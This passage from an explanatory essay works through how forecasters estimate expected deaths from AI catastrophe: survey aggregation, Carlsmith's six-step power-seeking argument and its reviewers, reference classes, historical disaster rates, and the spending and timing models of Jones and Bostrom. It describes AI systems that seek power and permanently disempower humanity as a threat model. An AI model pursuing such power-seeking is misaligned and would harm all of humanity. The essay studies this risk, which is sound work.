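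Expected deaths total 57.5 million. Extinction accounts for 71% of them, although it is the least likely outcome. The accident, which this person thinks will probably happen, accounts for 30 deaths. Lowering the probability of extinction from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce the total to 20.6 million.

So most of the sum depends on the probability that is hardest to check against experience, and people are bad at stating small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked college graduates for odds instead of percentages, the median answer for extinction caused by AI implied about 270 expected deaths, down from 164 million.

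### Why medians can't simply be multiplied

Surveys often publish only the median answer to each question. It is tempting to multiply the median probability of a disaster by the median share killed, but the result can be far too low. Suppose there are three experts:

| | Probability of disaster | Share killed | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expert B | 10% | 20% | 2% |
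| Expert C | 50% | 90% | 45% |

Multiplying the two medians (10% and 20%) gives 2% of humanity, or 164 million people. This is much lower than the average of the experts' own results, in the last column, which is 15.7%, or 1.3 billion people. Multiplying the two averages (20.3% and 40%) gives 8.1%, which is also too low because it ignores that the expert who thinks a disaster is most likely also expects it to kill the most people.

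The sound method is to multiply each person's own answers and then average the results, which requires the individual responses. One person can heavily influence that average, and here Expert C accounts for 96% of it. The 82 million figure above starts from a median, so it is a lower bound for someone who holds the median view and may be well below the panel's average.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

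Some researchers calculate the probability of disaster from the probabilities of individual steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to disaster into six steps, all of which must happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, gave his own probabilities for the same steps.

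| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 30% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 15% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% |
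| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **0.4%** |

The two men's estimates differ by at most a factor of 2.7 on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 13 because small differences in the same direction multiply. Other reviewers were much further apart. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%, about three million times as high.

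Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. He had already warned that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and that the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried optimistic and pessimistic numbers for the steps.

Multiplying a long chain of steps may also give an answer that is too low. People hesitate to call any step almost certain, so every extra step lowers the result. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. People also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, the world has already failed to make it safe, which should make the next step seem more likely. Kokotajlo worried about this bias, and his overall estimate of 65% is well above the 44% he would get by multiplying his six answers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an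 existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low.

Carlsmith tested for this bias by rewriting the argument in three steps, and again got about 5%. As he admitted, this is weak reassurance, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that AI could disempower people without all six steps happening, so the product of their probabilities is a lower limit even for the kind of disaster he had in mind.

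These totals are not probabilities of death. To calculate expected deaths, the sixth step should be replaced with the share of people killed, because whether disempowerment ruins humanity's long-term prospects doesn't affect how many people it kills. Without the sixth step, Carlsmith's original figures give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment and Garfinkel's give 0.54%. If disempowerment killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt supposes for a takeover, expected deaths would be about 220 million using Carlsmith's figures and 22 million using Garfinkel's.

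### Comparing AI with other threats

Another way to find a probability is to choose a reference class, a group of similar events, and count how often they ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff did this for superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). The results are priors, or starting estimates that people should adjust when they have more specific evidence.

| Reference class | Average chance of extinction |
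|---|---|
| Species that meet a newly intelligent species, as other animals met humans | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |

No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so Freitas-Groff calculated the figure for inventions with a standard statistical formula for events that have not yet occurred. If n threatening inventions have not caused extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). With seven past inventions that is about 6%, and with 80 it is 0.6%. The answer therefore depends heavily on which inventions one thinks would have seemed threatening at the time.

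The result also depends on how the figures within a class are combined. The 6.7% for species is an ordinary weighted average. The geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small values, is 0.5%. The ordinary average is the better choice for expected deaths if each figure might be the true probability, because the formula weighs uncertain outcomes in the same way.

Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. These averages correspond to between 2.5 million and 330 million expected deaths from extinction alone. Under the priors, AI taking control is much more likely than extinction. On average, AI ends up controlling between 16% and 26% of the resources that people now have.

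Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that the choice is subjective but thinks some comparisons are more plausible than others. The exercise is useful mainly because it shows the assumptions that support a high estimate, such as the belief that AI will treat humans roughly as humans have treated other large animals.

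### How often disasters have killed a tenth of humanity

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which works out to about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Disasters ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare, so an event that kills 10% of people has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about once in five centuries.

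If that rate continues, the chance of at least one such event by 2100 is about 14% (1 − 0.998⁷⁴). The panel's median expert expected about the same total risk if AI progress is rapid, but put the risk from causes other than AI at only about 5%. That expert must therefore think the older dangers have become much less deadly. Steinhardt offers some support for this view, noting that the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm, partly because famines have become rarer, although he worries that the peace between major powers may not last.

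His method can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction, which is the most important number in the calculation. If the same pattern held for disasters that kill all of humanity, one would happen about every 5,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the pattern must stop holding at some point before extinction.

History alone also can't determine AI's share of the risk, because new technology wasn't the direct cause of any of the 11 events. Steinhardt argues that AI resembles the things that did cause them, because it can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a new disease can, and AI systems may coordinate and seek power, as armies do. This is a reasonable argument for adding something to the historical rate, but it doesn't show how much to add.

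### Deaths, life-years, money and future people

A 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies and a 1% chance that everyone dies have the same expected number of deaths. Whether they are equally bad depends on whether one counts only these deaths or other losses too.

| What is counted | 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 1% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 82 million |
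| Life-years lost, at 40 years per death | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Value to an average American of avoiding the risk, at $10 million per life | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Future lives lost, out of 10¹⁶ | few, if survivors rebuild | 100 trillion |

The last row uses Bostrom's 2013 estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future. For anyone who gives those people full weight, as Parfit's comparison of wars suggests, the small chance of extinction is so much worse that the rest of the table hardly matters.

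Counting life-years doesn't change how these two risks compare with each other, but it does affect how they compare with ordinary deaths. Most people who die in a normal year are old, while the average victim of a disaster that killed people at random would lose about 40 years of life.

### What it would be worth paying

US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applied this figure to AI. By this standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

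That doesn't mean the country should spend so much, because the money might achieve little. Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows that the best share of national income to spend, s, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, a cautious value, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption, multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so the country should spend almost 2% of its income.

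In his main example, he is more optimistic about what money can do. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which people could eliminate with unlimited spending. Spending one year's national output would eliminate a quarter of the original risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67% and prevents a third of the expected deaths. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

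Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so the assumptions about effectiveness are probably the weakest part of the model.

### Counting the lives AI might save

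In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth. The answer changes greatly if AI also helps people live longer. In the 2025 paper, Jones calls it a surprising finding that fairly large risks can then be worth taking.

A rough calculation with the 2025 paper's assumptions shows why. If 40 years of life are worth $10 million, one year is worth about 4.5 times the average American's annual consumption. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, and under the formula Jones uses, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year only from 4.5 to 5.5. Someone with these preferences should accept at most an 18% risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth (1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5). They could accept up to a 50% risk for a life twice as long.

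Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so the 82 million expected deaths in the first worked example equal about 16 months of ordinary deaths. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it now would then increase life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies:

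(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also calculates how long to wait before launching while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. In his simplest model of timing, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Launching then would mean 2.6 billion expected deaths, but it is the best choice measured in life-years because each survivor gains so many years of life.

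This model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate and the same 5% safety progress, waiting would at first be better than launching if the risk were above about 12%, rather than 32%. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives. Both adjustments usually favour a somewhat later launch, while a better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one.

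A footnote in the paper allows x to stand for the expected share of people killed, which is the quantity in brackets in the formula for expected deaths. One reader concluded that the simple model would then treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrible, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both points are fair, and they mean that nobody should quote the 97% as a tolerable level of risk.

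The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring haste, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, though he suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, whereas in 2026 he deliberately counts only people who are already alive and leaves the other calculation for future work. His conclusions differ so much mainly because he is answering a different question. The two papers are compatible, and the later one doesn't mean he has stopped worrying about extinction.

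### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A trustworthy probability needs a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and in their view this risk has neither. If so, the estimates are personal judgements that look like measurements, and multiplying them by 8.2 billion makes them look more exact without adding evidence.

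Much of the evidence supports caution about the exact numbers in these calculations. Reviewers of a single report gave estimates that differed by a factor of three million, and Freitas-Groff's priors differ by a factor of more than 1,600. When Bostrom posted his own calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he recommended that readers not fixate on the specific numbers.

The best reply is that whatever a government does amounts to a bet, a point Carlsmith makes about decisions in general. A government that spends nothing on the risk is acting as if the risk were very small or impossible to reduce, even if no official ever writes down a probability. Stating the probability at least lets other people see the assumption and argue with it.

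A government may also only need to judge whether the risk is high enough to change its decision, without a precise figure. In Jones's main example, a ten-year extinction risk of 0.5% justifies spending 8.3% of national output each year, while a risk of 0.1% justifies spending nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody can reliably tell 0.5% from 0.1% either, which would be a fair objection to basing spending on that scale on such estimates.

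Their objection is weaker against less demanding measures, which can be worthwhile even if the risk is much lower. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that Garfinkel thinks major efforts to understand and reduce the risk are justified, even though he puts it at only 0.4%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would agree with him about that, but probably not about whether to stop building the technology.
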